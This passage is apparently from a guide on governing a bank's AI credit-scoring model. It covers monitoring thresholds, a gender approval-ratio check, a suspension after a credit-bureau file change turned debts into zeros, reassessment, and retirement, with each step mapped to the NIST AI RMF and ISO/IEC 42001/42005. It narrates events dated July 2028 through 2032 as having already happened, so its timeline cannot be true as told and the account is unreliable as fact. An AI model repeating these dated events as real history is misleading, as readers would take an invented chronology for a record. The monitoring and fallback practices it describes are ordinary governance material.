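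Because the credit union refuses only about 25 applicants a month, a retired loan officer could reread all their files in a day or two. The credit union can also limit itself to looking for large problems. Detecting a rise in errors from 5 to 10 per cent takes about 430 loans in each period, or roughly a year. To detect smaller changes, it needs the supplier to combine results from all its customers. The credit union should ask for those combined figures in the contract, along with a promise to report any problem that another customer finds.

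### Launch and routine review

The bank can compare its plan with three voluntary documents. NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023) groups the work under four functions, which are roughly to assign responsibility (govern), work out whom the system may affect (map), test it (measure) and act on the results (manage). NIST is revising the framework, partly because the White House told it to remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change. ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard for how an organisation manages its AI, and a company can seek certification against it. ISO/IEC 42005, published in May 2025, gives guidance on impact assessments.

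None of them gives numerical thresholds, so a bank that followed all three would still have to decide for itself whether a ratio of 0.87 is acceptable.

Before launch, the bank completes its silent run and writes its forecasts into the assessment: 5 per cent early errors, 5 per cent defaults and an approval ratio of at least 0.9. The chief risk officer signs the assessment. These steps cover the govern and map functions, and the clauses of ISO/IEC 42005 on responsibilities and approval.

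The bank also tests its fallback, which is to have loan officers read applications without a score. Reading 1,400 applications a month at half an hour each takes 700 hours, or about five full-time officers. The bank has only three, so it trains branch staff to help.

From February, the owners meet for an hour each month to review the figures. ISO/IEC 42001 requires an organisation to determine what it will monitor, by what methods and when, and to audit itself at planned intervals. NIST calls this the measure function. How often to monitor is still unsettled. Participants told Rao and colleagues that they did not know, and one asked, "Does continuous really mean continuous?" For this bank, the right interval depends mostly on the number of cases.

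In April the three-month ratio is 0.87, below both the forecast and the first trigger. The chief risk officer compares men and women with similar finances, and the ratio rises to 0.95. Much of the remaining gap comes from one input, months in the current job, which the bank's staff enter. They have been restarting the count when someone returns from parental leave. The bank changes the instruction, tests the effect on past applications and records the reason.

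### An alarm and a suspension

On July 3, 2028, the credit risk manager finds that the stability index for June was 0.135, with more applicants in the safest bands. The bank approved 890 loans that month, compared with about 808 in a usual month. The plan gives her ten working days to find the cause, even though the change looks like good news.

She calculates the index for each input and finds that applicants' recorded debts fell sharply on June 1. The credit bureau changed the format of its files that day, and debts from instalment plans now arrive as blanks, which the model treats as zero. The applicants are no safer than before, and some are borrowing more than they can repay. Early missed payments would not have shown this until the autumn.

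On July 5 the chief risk officer suspends the score. Officers read the applications without it, and customer service switches to a notice that does not mention software. The bank informs the supplier, whose other customers may use the same bureau. The bank's lawyers record whether the fault endangers fundamental rights, which would require the bank to tell the regulator too. When staff recalculate June's scores with the missing debts, 95 borrowers fall below the cut-off. The bank writes to each of them and offers smaller repayments or a free cancellation.

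Under the NIST framework, this belongs to the manage function, which includes having a way to deactivate a system that doesn't perform as intended. ISO/IEC 42001 requires the organisation to correct the failure, deal with its consequences and consider how to remove the cause.

Responsibility for catching the fault is harder to assign. The bureau changed the file, the supplier wrote a model that treats a blank as zero, and the bank used the result for a month. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (November 2026) listed the responsibilities of developers, deployers and users as a subject for future work ("SI", for "super intelligence", is the US government's new term for AI). Until there is guidance on this, the bank has to assign these responsibilities in its contracts.

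### Reassessment

The supplier sends a corrected version that rejects blank debts. The bank tests it on June's 1,400 applications, and the index falls to 0.02. Before restarting the model, the bank also reopens the impact assessment, as ISO/IEC 42001 requires when an organisation plans significant changes, and asks what else the assessment missed.

The plan was written as if only the supplier could introduce changes, so it had a row for model versions but none for the data the bank buys from others. The bank adds a daily check on the share of blank values in each input, with an alert when that share reaches twice its usual level. This check would have triggered an alert on June 2. It costs almost nothing and, unlike the index, does not need a month of applicant data.

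The assessment had also treated wrong refusals as the only harm to applicants. The new version adds the harm to people who receive loans they can't afford, and the bank starts measuring how many borrowers ask for help with repayments.

An outsider might have noticed both gaps earlier. Kim and colleagues designed their method for outside reviews, with interview questions for each group involved and a scale for rating an organisation's practices. They tried it on a document-tagging tool at a company and a housing tool at a public agency, and asked six experts for their views. The early results were encouraging, but Kim and colleagues do not claim to show that better processes cause better outcomes. A few days of an independent reviewer's time each year would be a modest expense for the bank.

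The chief risk officer signs the new assessment, customer service restores the notice with the new version number, and scoring resumes. For the next three months the bank rereads 100 refusals a month instead of 50.

### Retirement

In 2032 the supplier announces that it will stop supporting the model. The bank might have retired it earlier if, for instance, defaults had stayed outside the forecast range after two recalibrations. The plan should include such a condition from launch, because a team that has spent years on a system will usually ask for one more attempt to fix it.

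arc42's *NIST AI RMF* points out that the NIST framework covers a system's risks through to its decommissioning. Switching off the software is the easiest part of retiring a loan model. The bank first runs the new model silently alongside the old one for three months to set new baselines. It then looks for other uses of the old score and finds that the marketing department has been using it to choose whom to offer credit cards. Without this check, marketing would have kept basing its offers on scores that no one was updating.

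The bank also remains responsible for past decisions after it stops using the software. A five-year loan from the model's last month runs until 2037, and a refused applicant may complain long after the supplier has closed the service. The bank keeps the inputs, score, model version, reasons and notice for each decision for as long as the law allows people to challenge it, then deletes them. It deletes any remaining sensitive data at once, because it no longer needs that data to correct bias in this model. The contract should require the supplier to delete its copies of applicants' data and, for a fixed period, to answer questions about how the old versions worked.

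The last entry in the file compares the 2027 forecasts with five years of results, including the 95 loans from June 2028. Staff who assess the successor system can start from those figures instead of the supplier's brochure.
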